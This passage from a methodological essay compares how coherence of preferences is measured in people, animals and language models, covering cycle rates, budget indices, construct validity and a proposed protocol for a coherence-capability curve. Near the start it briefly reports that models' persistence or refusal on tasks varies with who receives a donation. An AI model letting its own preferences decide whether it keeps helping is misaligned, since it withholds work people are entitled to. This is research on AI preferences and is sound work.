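It is also hard to make such a promise believable. Under a forum post about the result, *do llms have desires*, a commenter wrote that it is hardly realistic to tell a model that human lives depend on its essay. The reply was that a more natural task is difficult to design without hinting at what the tester wants, and that the model will notice the hint and act on it. People's essays might not reflect their preferences much better. A man who cares more about malaria than about opera may write equally good essays for both, especially if he always tries to write well.

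Preferences may affect other behaviour more than they affect the quality of writing. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task earns a donation, how long models persist depends on who receives the money. This fits the refusals that Slama and colleagues found, since both involve deciding whether to keep helping. Once a model has started to write, its training to be helpful may leave little room for other influences. If so, tests of whether a model's preferences affect its behaviour should look at which tasks it refuses or abandons, as well as how well it performs.

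### Which comparisons are possible

Two scores are comparable in this respect if both come from choices with consequences or both come from choices without them.

| Pair | Revealed preferences | Stated preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Two animal species, or an animal and a person | Yes, if both consume the reward | No |
| Two people | Yes | Yes |
| A person and a model | Possibly, on tasks that both have to do | Yes, with the same options and the same neutral answers |
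| Two models | Possibly, on tasks that both have to do | Yes, under the same conditions |
| An animal and a model | Not yet | No |

It is fair to compare the monkeys that drank the liquids they chose with the people who drank the milkshakes. The comparison is weaker between a starling that works for food and an adult who divides points between two accounts, because the adult gets money and will eat regardless of how they divide the points.

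The simplest fair way to compare people and models is to use stated preferences. A person can choose between May's marriage partners or two short descriptions of world events just as a model can, and neither will receive what they choose. Wang and colleagues' design would also work for revealed preferences, because people can pick a question and answer it, and a group of ten questions needs only 45 choices. Their study had no human participants, so we don't yet know whether a person would choose in cycles more or less often than the models did. Even with human participants, the comparison would be imperfect, because the work takes a person time and effort but may not take anything the model cares about.

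No one has measured the same kind of preference in both animals and models. The closest candidate is the choice between more and less work. A model chose between converting 20 temperatures and converting 40, and a rat could similarly choose between pressing a lever 20 times and pressing it 40 times. But a rat presses levers for food, and no one knows what the equivalent reward would be for a model.

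People can take both kinds of test, so a tester could compare animals with models indirectly, by comparing animals with people on real rewards and people with models on descriptions. This works only if people are about equally coherent on both tests, which she would have to check by giving the same people the same options with and without consequences. Suppose their cycle rate is 4% when they receive what they choose and 12% when they don't. A model with a 12% rate on the descriptions would match people on stated preferences, but she still couldn't conclude that it is as coherent as a monkey with a 4% rate when choosing between juice rewards. She would have to assume that real consequences would also cut the model's rate by two-thirds, and nothing measured so far supports that assumption.

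## Checking whether the measures agree

Researchers call both the cycle rate and the CCEI measures of coherence, and both can be calculated from choices with real consequences, but they may not measure the same property. To show that they do, researchers have to find that entities that score well on one tend to score well on the other. Psychologists have long had the same problem measuring intelligence and anxiety, and their methods carry over to coherence fairly well.

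### How psychologists validate a measure

Testers can't check an anxiety questionnaire against a known amount of anxiety, as they could check a bathroom scale against a known weight. In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed another kind of check, which they called construct validity. A construct is the property a measure is supposed to capture. The tester writes down what a theory predicts about the construct, for instance that people are more anxious before surgery than after, and checks whether the scores match. If they don't, either the measure or the theory is wrong. A theory of coherence might predict that entities with few preference cycles lose less to a trader who offers them swaps.

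In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske recommended measuring at least two properties in the same people, each by at least two methods. Psychologists call a table of the resulting correlations a multitrait-multimethod table. The example below uses invented numbers for two properties, one-time consistency and stability. Each figure in brackets is a measure's correlation with itself on a retest.

| | Consistency, pairs | Stability, pairs | Consistency, budgets | Stability, budgets |
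|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, pairs | (0.8) | | | |
| Stability, pairs | 0.6 | (0.8) | | |
| Consistency, budgets | 0.2 | 0.1 | (0.7) | |
| Stability, budgets | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | (0.7) |

The two measures of consistency, one from pairs and one from budgets, correlate at only 0.2, while consistency and stability correlate at 0.6 when both come from pairs. Such scores would reflect how people handle pairs or budgets more than they reflect either property. Some correlation within a method is unavoidable, since random slips produce both cycles and changed answers, but correlations between methods for the same property ought to be much higher than 0.2.

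The most important other property to measure alongside coherence is capability. If a coherence test correlates with exam results as strongly as with other coherence tests, it may be measuring capability instead of coherence.

### When equal scores mean equal coherence

A test has measurement invariance if a given score corresponds to the same level of the construct in every group. Suppose true coherence runs from 0 to 10 and, apart from noise, a test converts it into a score using a different formula for each group.

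| Group | Score | Coherence of a member who scores 80 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50 + 5 × coherence | 6 |
| Models | 40 + 5 × coherence | 8 |
| Bees | 40 + 4 × coherence | 10 |

Psychologists distinguish three levels of invariance, and each permits more comparisons than the one before.

- Same structure: the same tests capture the construct in both groups. People and bees meet this condition here, so a tester can ask whether coherence rises with age in each group, but not which group is more coherent.
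- Same units: a given difference in score also means the same difference in coherence. A gain of 10 points is 2 units of coherence for people and for models, so she can compare how much each gained from practice.
- Same zero point: the formulas match completely. Only then can she conclude that a person and a model with equal scores are equally coherent.

Position bias could lower every model's score by a fixed amount, which shifts the zero point. Spacing the options more closely could change how much the score moves for a given change in coherence, which changes the units.

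To work out these formulas, the tester needs results from several tests in each group, with at least some questions in common across groups. She fits a formula to each group separately, then requires the formulas to match and checks whether they fit the data noticeably worse. She could do this for people and models, because they can answer the same written questions. A bee and a model have no questions in common, and no one seems to have established that even the structure is the same for both.

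### Retesting people's budget scores

A measure that gives inconsistent results when the same people are retested can't agree well with other measures. *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements* (Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues, 2022) checked for this problem by testing the same people's budget choices twice. In the first study, 53 people made 20 decisions about dividing imaginary money between themselves and their best friend at varying exchange rates. They did this with a diagram, a slider and a list of bundles, then repeated all three. In the second study, 148 people faced 40 budgets, and 97 of these people returned five months later for the diagram task.

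Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. If B is the variance between people's long-run scores and W is the variance between one person's repeated scores, then

reliability = B / (B + W).

By the standard that Nitsch and colleagues used, values below 0.5 are poor and values from 0.75 are good.

| Reliability of the CCEI | First study | Second study |
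|---|---|---|
| Same format, tested twice | 0.28 to 0.63 | 0.43 to 0.52 |
| Different formats | 0.07 and 0.36 | 0.41 and 0.37 |
| Five months later | | 0.51 |

They also reanalysed five published data sets, mostly by comparing one half of a person's choices with the other half, and found values from 0.18 to 0.50. Choi and colleagues' Dutch panel gave 0.50, and data from the 154 people whose choices Aguiar and Kashaev analysed gave 0.41. The values also depended on the index used. The Houtman-Maks index gave only 0.16 in the Dutch data, but in another data set it gave 0.69 where the CCEI gave 0.18.

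Nitsch and colleagues tentatively attribute the low values to small differences between people. Most participants were highly consistent, and letting them revise some of their choices didn't make the scores more reliable. A person's earlier score was about twice as bad at predicting their later score as the population average was.

If they are right, the CCEI might work better for comparing different kinds of entity than for comparing adults. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.05 both for different people's long-run scores and for one person's repeated scores. The reliability is then 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.0025) = 0.5. If the tester adds other entities and the standard deviation of the long-run scores rises to 0.15, the reliability rises to 0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.0025) = 0.9, even though the test is no better. But a reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. For example, the shopper who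 spends every budget on apples gets a perfect CCEI every time.

Low reliability also limits correlations between measures. Two measures with a reliability of 0.5 should correlate at no more than √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, even if they capture exactly the same property. In the second study, different formats correlated with each other at about 0.39 on average, and each format correlated with itself at about 0.48. Dividing 0.39 by 0.48 gives roughly 0.8, so the three formats probably measure nearly the same thing, only imprecisely. They are all budget tests, though, so this result doesn't show whether budgets and pairs agree.

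Nitsch and colleagues also question the idea of consistency as a trait. Economists designed revealed-preference tests to check whether a set of choices fits a preference ordering, and later researchers began to treat the result as a trait of the chooser. Some have equated consistency with the quality of a person's decisions, and others with how people respond to policy, which are related to consistency but distinct from it.

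### Batteries of decision tasks

Psychologists have given the same people several different decision tasks, which is closer to what Campbell and Fiske wanted. *Decision-making competence* (Parker and Fischhoff, 2005) found small positive correlations among seven tasks given to young people. *Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence* (Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff, 2007) developed an adult version, also with seven tasks. It reports that people performed relatively consistently across the tasks and that the combined score was reliable.

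Only some of these tasks test coherence. In one, people choose between ways of protecting animals from a pesticide, with the outcomes described as gains in some questions and losses in others. In another, they estimate the chance that they will have a car accident in the next year and the chance that they will drive accident-free. The two estimates should add up to 100%. Other tasks, such as picking the DVD player that fits a stated rule, have a right answer.

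Path Independence, the task closest to the axioms of decision theory, tested whether people chose differently when a gamble came in two stages instead of one. Researchers later dropped it. *Adult - Decision Making Competence*, a summary of the battery by the UBC Sauder business school, gives low reliability and validity as the reason, and *Validation of the adult decision-making competence in Slovak students* mentions its low correlations with the other tasks. So the remaining tasks may correlate with each other without measuring coherence as decision theorists define it.

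The measures may correlate partly because they all draw on general ability. According to UBC Sauder, the combined score correlates at 0.61 with Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning with patterns, and at 0.29 with an inventory of how people's real decisions turned out. *Robustness of Adult Decision-Making Competence* reports that people's scores at 19 correlated with their scores at 30, but general ability could also explain that.

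### Twelve models and six axioms

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster tested 12 models on six conditions, using assets described by their expected return and risk. Every model scored perfectly on two of them, preferring an asset with a higher return and lower risk, and changing its preferences smoothly as the assets changed. The table shows how five of the models scored on three of the other conditions, with 1 being a perfect score.

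| Model | Transitivity | Treats identical options alike | Independence | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 | 1.48 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 | 0.38 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 | 0.39 |

The transitivity score covers only triples in which the first two choices form a chain, such as X over Y and Y over Z, so choosing at random would give a score of about 0.5. The seven models with openly available weights scored from 0.957 to 1.000, and Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest score of any model. Buchanan and Foster removed position bias before calculating this score. When they offered the same asset as both option A and option B, most models nearly always picked the same label each time.

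The independence score comes from adding a third asset that is worse than both of the others. This is a decoy test that applies the constant-ratio rule. If the logarithm of the odds between the original two shifts by D, the score is

2 / (1 + e^|D|).

A score of 0.920 corresponds to odds that change by a factor of about 1.2, and Gemma's score of 0.122 corresponds to a factor of about 15. If the odds fall by a factor of 15 from 3,000:1 to 200:1, what the model picks hardly changes, so a model can fail this test badly and still have almost no cycles.

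Much of the variation in independence seems to come from how decisive the models are. The last column gives each model's scale, which is how much its log-odds move when an asset's value changes by one unit. If a model has a large scale, its log-odds will shift a lot even if the decoy changes its valuations only slightly. The rank correlation between scale and independence is −0.96 among the seven open models. It weakens to −0.58 across all 12 models, mainly because of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which has a large scale and a fairly good independence score.

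Buchanan and Foster write that independence varies strongly with how a model treats identical options, but the correlation between the two across their 12 models is only about 0.24. Independence and transitivity correlate at about 0.16. This low correlation is weak evidence that they are separate properties, because 11 of the 12 transitivity scores are above 0.95 and so vary too little to show much about how transitivity relates to independence.

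### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes used by Mazeika and colleagues and wrote seven versions of each, ranked from worst to best. One set might range from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one. They kept 100 sets and had models compare every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model that prefers a mediocre generator to another statement should also prefer a better generator to it, so the model should never choose the generator less often as its quality rises.

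The study covered ten models, six of them both with and without reasoning. When the models compared two versions from the same ladder, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. When they compared versions with the other statements, a version's share of wins rose with its quality in 77.2% of cases, according to a test for an ordered trend. But the share rose or stayed level at every step of the ladder in only 59.5% of cases.

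Larger models didn't always do better. Without reasoning, the smallest GPT-5.4 model kept the steps in order 25.3% of the time, the mid-sized one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Reasoning raised all three scores, but the mid-sized model still did best. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models are.

Their main score penalizes even small dips but not flat lines. A model that rejects every version of the generator passes without showing any trend, because its share stays at zero and never falls. This helps explain why models that do better on one score tend to do worse on the other. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning kept the steps in order most often (80.1%) but showed a trend least often (58.0%). It had also written the ladders, which may have helped it.

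GLM-4.5's base version, which was trained only to predict text, kept the steps in order only 10.1% of the time but showed a trend in 87.4% of cases. Ajayi and colleagues scored this model from its probabilities instead of its answers, so a dip of less than a percentage point could count as a failure.

Across the 16 setups, the two scores correlate at −0.54. The step-order score correlates at 0.81 with how well a fitted model predicts held-out choices. Depending on which pair they compare, a researcher could therefore report that the measures agree or conflict, even though all three come from the same answers.

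### Four artificial choosers

Conflicts like these are easiest to see with choosers whose rules we know. One flips a coin, one always takes the first option, and one wants only apples. A fourth ranks baskets of apples and pears sensibly, but when choosing between two baskets, she picks the one she ranks lower 10% of the time.

The tester shuffles the order of each pair. Her budget test uses many crossing budgets, and every list starts with the apples-only basket. On the ladders, she compares each version with its rival ten times in each order, and slips are independent. For the Brier version of error-incoherence, her target matches the fourth chooser's ranking.

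| Measure | Coin-flipper | Always first | Apples only | Ranks, with 10% slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle rate | 25% | 25% | 0% | 9% |
| Repeat agreement | 50% | 50% | 100% | 82% |
| CCEI | Nearly always below 1 | 1 | 1 | Usually below 1 |
| Held-out choices predicted | 50% | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Ladders with no dip | 0.2% | 100% | 100% | Under 4% |
| Error-incoherence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |

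The apple buyer gets the best possible score on every measure. The chooser that always takes the first option does as badly as the coin-flipper on cycles but has a perfect CCEI. It also passes every ladder, because it picks each version exactly half the time. The chooser with a sensible ranking almost never passes a ladder, because a single chance dip in its six steps is enough to fail it. Ajayi and colleagues avoided most of this noise by setting the temperature to zero.

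Error-incoherence makes the fourth chooser look the least coherent of all. She is usually right, so most of her remaining error is variance.

Before testing any humans, animals or models, a researcher can run simulated choosers like these through the procedure, then publish their scores beside the real results. If the chooser that always takes the first option scores as more coherent than most of the real subjects, the measure needs changing.

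### Where the data are missing

The next table shows which measures researchers have applied to which entities. A dash means that no well-known study fills the gap.

| Measure | People | Animals | Ant colonies | Organisations | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle rate | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Effect of a decoy | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Budget indices | Yes | Yes, but pooled for worms | – | – | Yes |
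| Utility-model fit | Yes | A few monkeys | – | – | Yes |
| Expert ratings | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Error-incoherence | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Ladders | – | – | – | – | Yes |

Expert ratings are the only measure for organisations, and the raters disagreed most on those scores. Decoy tests cover more kinds of entity than cycle rates do, but their options and scoring rules differ between studies.

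No one has collected all the measures on the same entities, so nobody can fill in a full multitrait-multimethod table for coherence. The closest substitute is to compare two models that appear in several studies, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o had a higher CCEI in the risk task that Wang, Yao and colleagues ran (1.000 against 0.953) and slightly better transitivity in Buchanan and Foster's test. But it did far worse on independence and on treating identical options alike. Two models can't give a meaningful correlation, and the prompts differed, but we would not expect this pattern if all four scores measured one property.

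Language models would be the easiest place to start, since a tester could give 30 of them every test in the table. But 30 models may provide far fewer than 30 independent cases, because models from one company often share data and training methods. The tester would also have to check that the measures still agree among models of similar capability.

The obstacle with people is fatigue. In the second study by Nitsch and colleagues, 10 participants felt very fatigued after the first round of tasks, and 29 did after the second. Spreading the tests over several days would help, but people's preferences could change between tests and make the measures seem to disagree.

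## Building a curve of coherence against capability

The curve plots coherence on the vertical axis against capability on the horizontal axis. Even if a tester had trustworthy coherence scores for bees, people and language models, she would still need a measure of capability that means the same thing in all three groups, and none of the usual measures does.

### Choosing a capability axis

Brain volume works as a measure of capability for animals and people, but language models have no brains, and their weights aren't neurons. Volume is also only a rough guide to how many neurons a brain has. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, point out that a bigger brain doesn't necessarily have more neurons, because groups of mammals differ in how tightly they pack them. Neuron counts might make a better axis,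 although the researchers still lacked the counts they needed for birds. It's also unclear how to count an ant colony, where many ants, each with a small brain, choose one nest together.

IQ compares a person with other people, so a score of 115 means that someone did better than about 84% of people of the same age. Combining many kinds of puzzle in one score makes sense because people who are good at one kind tend to be good at the others. A bee can't take the test, and although a model can answer most of the puzzles, it may have read them in training, and its skill at one kind may not predict its skill at the others as a person's does.

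Benchmark indices combine a model's results on many tests. Wang and colleagues had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. They used a benchmark index because many of the models already scored near the maximum on MMLU, the exam Mazeika and colleagues used. The choice of index mattered little among those models, since the index's rank correlation with six other measures ran from 0.75, for ratings based on users' votes, to 0.97, for a hard science exam. People could take some of the tests in such an index, but animals couldn't take any.

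The way a capability index is built can also link it to coherence. A model that answers erratically will get more exam questions wrong and produce more preference cycles, so the same noise lowers both its capability score and its coherence score. The tester can reduce this problem by asking each exam question several times and scoring the most common answer.

She could also base the axis on solving practical problems. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* does this for 15 species of songbird, with 12 to 19 birds from each. The birds had to remove four kinds of obstacle to reach food, and each kind required a different movement. Species' results on the four tasks were related, so the researchers averaged the number of trials each species needed across the tasks.

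That seems a reasonable axis for songbirds, but the ranking of even close relatives can depend on the task. According to *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?*, Clark's nutcrackers, which store food, typically beat other members of the crow family at spatial tasks, while the very sociable pinyon jays do better at tasks that resemble social life. Extending the axis to people and models is harder. An adult would solve the songbirds' four tasks immediately, and a songbird would fail every question in a benchmark index, so neither set of tasks shows how far apart the two are in capability.

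### Self-control in 36 species

*The Evolution of Self-Control* (MacLean, Hare and colleagues, 2014) provides the closest thing to a capability-coherence curve for animals. The researchers gave 567 animals from 36 species one or both of two tasks, using the same procedure everywhere, and compared the scores with brain volume.

In the cylinder task, an animal learned to take food from the open ends of an opaque tube. The experimenter then swapped in a transparent tube, and on each of ten attempts the animal had to go round to an end instead of bumping into the side nearest the food. In the A-not-B task, the animal found food in container A three times, then watched the experimenter move the food to container B and had one attempt to find it. Both tasks have a right answer, so the scores are closer to task reliability than to coherence, but the study's design is useful here.

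Brain volume accounted for 43% to 60% of the variation between species, both in scores on the cylinder task and in the average score on the two tasks. Brain volume relative to body size accounted for only 3% of the variation in the average. On the A-not-B task alone, the relation between brain volume and score was weak with the Asian elephant included and strong without it, because the elephant had the largest brain and the lowest score.

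Only seven of the 36 species were birds, so Kabadayi and his colleagues gave the cylinder task to five ravens, ten New Caledonian crows and ten jackdaws. The table compares their results with some of the earlier results for mammals.

| Species | Brain volume | Correct attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gorilla | 490 cm³ | 94% |
| Chimpanzee | 368 cm³ | 100% |
| Grey wolf | 127 cm³ | 77% |
| Coyote | 85 cm³ | 95% |
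| Raven | 14.5 cm³ | 100% |
| New Caledonian crow | 7.3 cm³ | 92% |
| Jackdaw | 5.2 cm³ | 97% |

The ravens scored as well as the chimpanzees, although ravens' brains are about 25 times smaller. Among the ten bird species with results, larger brains went with higher scores, as they did among primates. So brain volume can serve as an axis for birds or for primates, but one line can't fit both groups. The task was also too easy to separate the best performers, since the ravens and chimpanzees made no mistakes.

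Other critics question whether the tasks measured self-control. Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, argues that the results are not evidence about how self-control evolved, because in his view self-control requires a choice between a reward and a better one that is harder to get, for example because the animal has to wait for it. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* (2017) suggests that the cylinder task may simply be a bad test for parrots, which are among the best animals at waiting for a larger reward.

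Experience also affects scores. In four of the seven original bird species, scores rose over the ten attempts, which suggests that the birds were still learning about transparent surfaces. Kabadayi's birds had been exposed to such surfaces since they were young. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* (Loyant, Collins and Joly, 2025) also describes an experiment in which New Caledonian crows did better on the A-not-B task after they had practised following a person's hand. Some of the differences between species may therefore come from how the animals grew up.

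The A-not-B task used three containers, so an animal that guessed would be right a third of the time. In *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, Dunbar and Shultz (2025) compared the scores with chance, which MacLean and his colleagues had not done, and found that only monkeys and apes scored above chance. They also analysed five supposed tests of inhibition from another study of primates. The results fell into two clusters, with the A-not-B task in one and three tasks about reaching past obstacles or tempting positions in the other. A species' place on the vertical axis can therefore depend on which test the researchers used. Loyant and her colleagues report that great apes average close to 100% on the cylinder task but only 24% on a task where pushing the wrong door knocks the food out of reach.

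Their review also raises a problem for validating a measure by comparing species. Across species, scores on MacLean's two tasks correlated at 0.53, but when Völter and colleagues looked at individual animals, they found no correlation between the tasks. This could happen if species differ in eyesight, upbringing or use of their hands in ways that affect both tasks, while individuals of one species mostly share these things. It could also happen because one attempt per animal gives a very noisy score. Either way, two coherence measures that agree when we compare bees, people and models may still not measure the same property.

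### Relatives and pooled groups

Chimpanzees and bonobos are alike partly because they share a recent ancestor, so they don't count as two independent pieces of evidence about large brains. MacLean and his colleagues found that closely related species usually had similar scores, and used a regression that allows for this. Dunbar and Shultz didn't correct for relatedness, because earlier analyses had found that it didn't affect their results. Reporting the trend with and without the correction would be safer.

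Models have relatives too. Of the 20 models that Wang and his colleagues tested, 11 came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. If n models come in families of m, and the scores of two models from one family correlate at ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

unrelated models. With 20 models in families of four and a ρ of 0.6, that is about seven. A trend loses as much precision as an average only if capability varies mainly between companies. Comparing small and large models from the same company avoids much of the problem.

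Leaving out each family of models in turn is a useful check. Wang and his colleagues did this for the link between capability and avoiding dull work, which was weakest without Google's Gemini models (r = 0.49). The check would be just as useful for cycle rates. It can't catch every relation between families, because companies train on much of the same public text and may use each other's models to produce training data. The 20 models ranked the ten types of question in much the same order, with a median correlation of 0.79 between pairs of models. This is a reason not to treat ten companies as ten independent experiments, although similar preferences don't imply similar coherence.

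Pooling groups can do more damage than pooling relatives. In this invented example, a higher score means more coherence.

| Group | Capability of three members | Their coherence scores |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 1, 2, 3 | 50, 45, 40 |
| People | 4, 5, 6 | 70, 65, 60 |
| Models | 7, 8, 9 | 90, 85, 80 |

Coherence falls with capability within every group, but a line through all nine data points rises, with a correlation of 0.84. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. Suppose the tester discovers that widely spaced options added 40 points to every model's score and 20 to every person's. If she subtracts those points, the correlation across all nine becomes −0.32, although the trend within each group stays the same.

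The horizontal axis can cause the same problem. If she keeps the same scores but ranks people as more capable than current models, the two groups swap places and the correlation drops from 0.84 to 0.38.

Pooling models hid trends in Wang and his colleagues' results. Across all 20 models, the tendency to pick the shorter version of a creative task had almost no correlation with capability (r = −0.03), because models that reason before answering showed the opposite trend from those that don't, and the two trends cancelled out.

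### A protocol for the curve

A tester who wants to put several groups on one curve could proceed as follows.

1. Fix the claim and the options. "Larger models have more consistent rankings" needs different data from "AI systems choose more consistently than people do". She should also settle the capability measure and the sample, for example two models from each of ten companies, so that she can't drop an awkward point later.
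2. Use choices with consequences. If she can't arrange this for the models, she should leave the animals out and compare people and models on descriptions.
3. Match option spacing. As before, a pilot can find neighbouring options that split at the same rate for every entity, such as 75 to 25.
4. Measure repeat agreement. She shows each pair at least twice, with other choices in between. A pair that splits 75 to 25 should give the same answer twice about 63% of the time. If one entity agrees with itself far more often, the matching has failed.
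5. Randomise presentation, and score each order separately before combining them.
6. Match test power. A coin-flipper is much more likely to produce a cycle among five options than among three, so if she counts how many subjects have no cycles, all of them need the same number of options.
7. Score individuals before averaging. Each bird, person and model version gets its own score and margin of error. If a point stands for a species, she should test a second population. MacLean and his colleagues did so for five species on the cylinder task, and the scores from different sites correlated at 0.95.
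8. Use at least two measures, taken from different procedures, such as cycles in pairs and violations in budgets. She draws a separate curve for each.
9. Test measurement invariance. Comparing slopes requires the same units in each group, and comparing heights also requires the same zero point.
10. Publish the rule for abandoning the pooled curve. She has to do this before she collects the real choices. The rule might say that she will report only separate trends if the invariance test fails, if the two measures put the groups in a different order, or if leaving out one company or one family of species reverses the pooled slope. The elephant shows how much a single point can matter.

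### A bird, a person and a model

If a tester follows this protocol with a bird, a person and a model, but step 3 fails because she can't find options that make the model waver as much as the bird, she can still test whether each subject's choices form more cycles than its own noise predicts.

If noise is equal on every pair, repeat agreement is enough to work out p, the chance of following the true ranking:

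p = (1 + √(2 × repeat agreement − 1)) / 2.

The expected cycle rate is then p(1 − p), as before.

| | Repeat agreement | p | Cycle rate from noise alone | Observed cycle rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.68 | 0.80 | 16% | 16% |
| Person | 0.82 | 0.90 | 9% | 9% |
| Model | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1% | 3% |

The model has the fewest cycles but is the only one with more than noise alone would produce. Coherence therefore rises from the bird to the model if the tester plots the observed rates, but the model is the least coherent if she plots the excess over noise. The observed rate is the better guide to how often the next set of choices will contain a cycle, while the excess is better evidence of preferences that don't fit a ranking.

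Even the excess isn't quite comparable, because noise also breaks up real cycles. A triple with truly cyclic preferences shows a cycle 97% of the time when p is 0.99, but only 52% of the time when p is 0.8. To allow for this, the tester can estimate the share of triples that are truly cyclic:

(observed rate − rate from noise) / (2 × repeat agreement − 1).

For the model, this gives 0.02 / 0.96, or about 2%. If the bird had the same share, its cycle rate would rise only from 16% to about 16.75%. With 300 separate triples, luck alone would typically move the bird's rate by about 2 percentage points. The tester would need roughly 9,600 triples for the difference to reach two standard errors, far more than a bird will complete. For the model, 300 triples would give 9 cycles instead of the 3 expected from noise, which would seldom happen by luck. So the bird may have as many cyclic preferences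 as the model, and the test would not detect them.

All these figures assume that every pair is equally noisy. If all the language model's slips fell on the two options furthest apart in each triple, noise alone could produce a cycle rate of 3.1% at an average repeat agreement of 0.98, and the excess would disappear. That pattern would be unusual, because in a random utility model slips fall mostly on options close in value. Noise would then usually produce fewer cycles than the table predicts, so the language model's excess would be larger, and the bird and the person might also show an excess.

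The calculation also assumes that slips are independent, that position has no effect, and that the entity's preferences stay the same. A person who remembers her first answer may repeat it, which raises her repeat agreement and makes ordinary slips look like an excess of cycles. A bird that eats between the two showings may change its mind, which lowers its repeat agreement and can hide real cycles. The tester should check for order effects and consider the time between repeats before interpreting a gap of two percentage points.

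### What a single group can show

To show a trend among models, researchers need to give them all the same test, include enough models from different families, and check that position bias or noise doesn't account for the change. They don't need a capability scale that includes bees, or a test with the same zero point in every group. The fall in cycles that Wang and his colleagues found is evidence of such a trend, and testing more models could settle the remaining doubts about position bias and relatedness. The songbird researchers' design could provide similar evidence for birds if the birds also chose repeatedly among five foods.

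To pool humans, animals and models in one curve, a tester also has to place them on the same scale of capability, give them comparable options and stakes, and show that equal scores mean equal coherence. She needs people to take the same tests, too. If preference cycles became less common as capability rose among both songbirds and models, she could report the same trend in both groups, but she couldn't tell from that whether a typical model is more coherent than a typical songbird.
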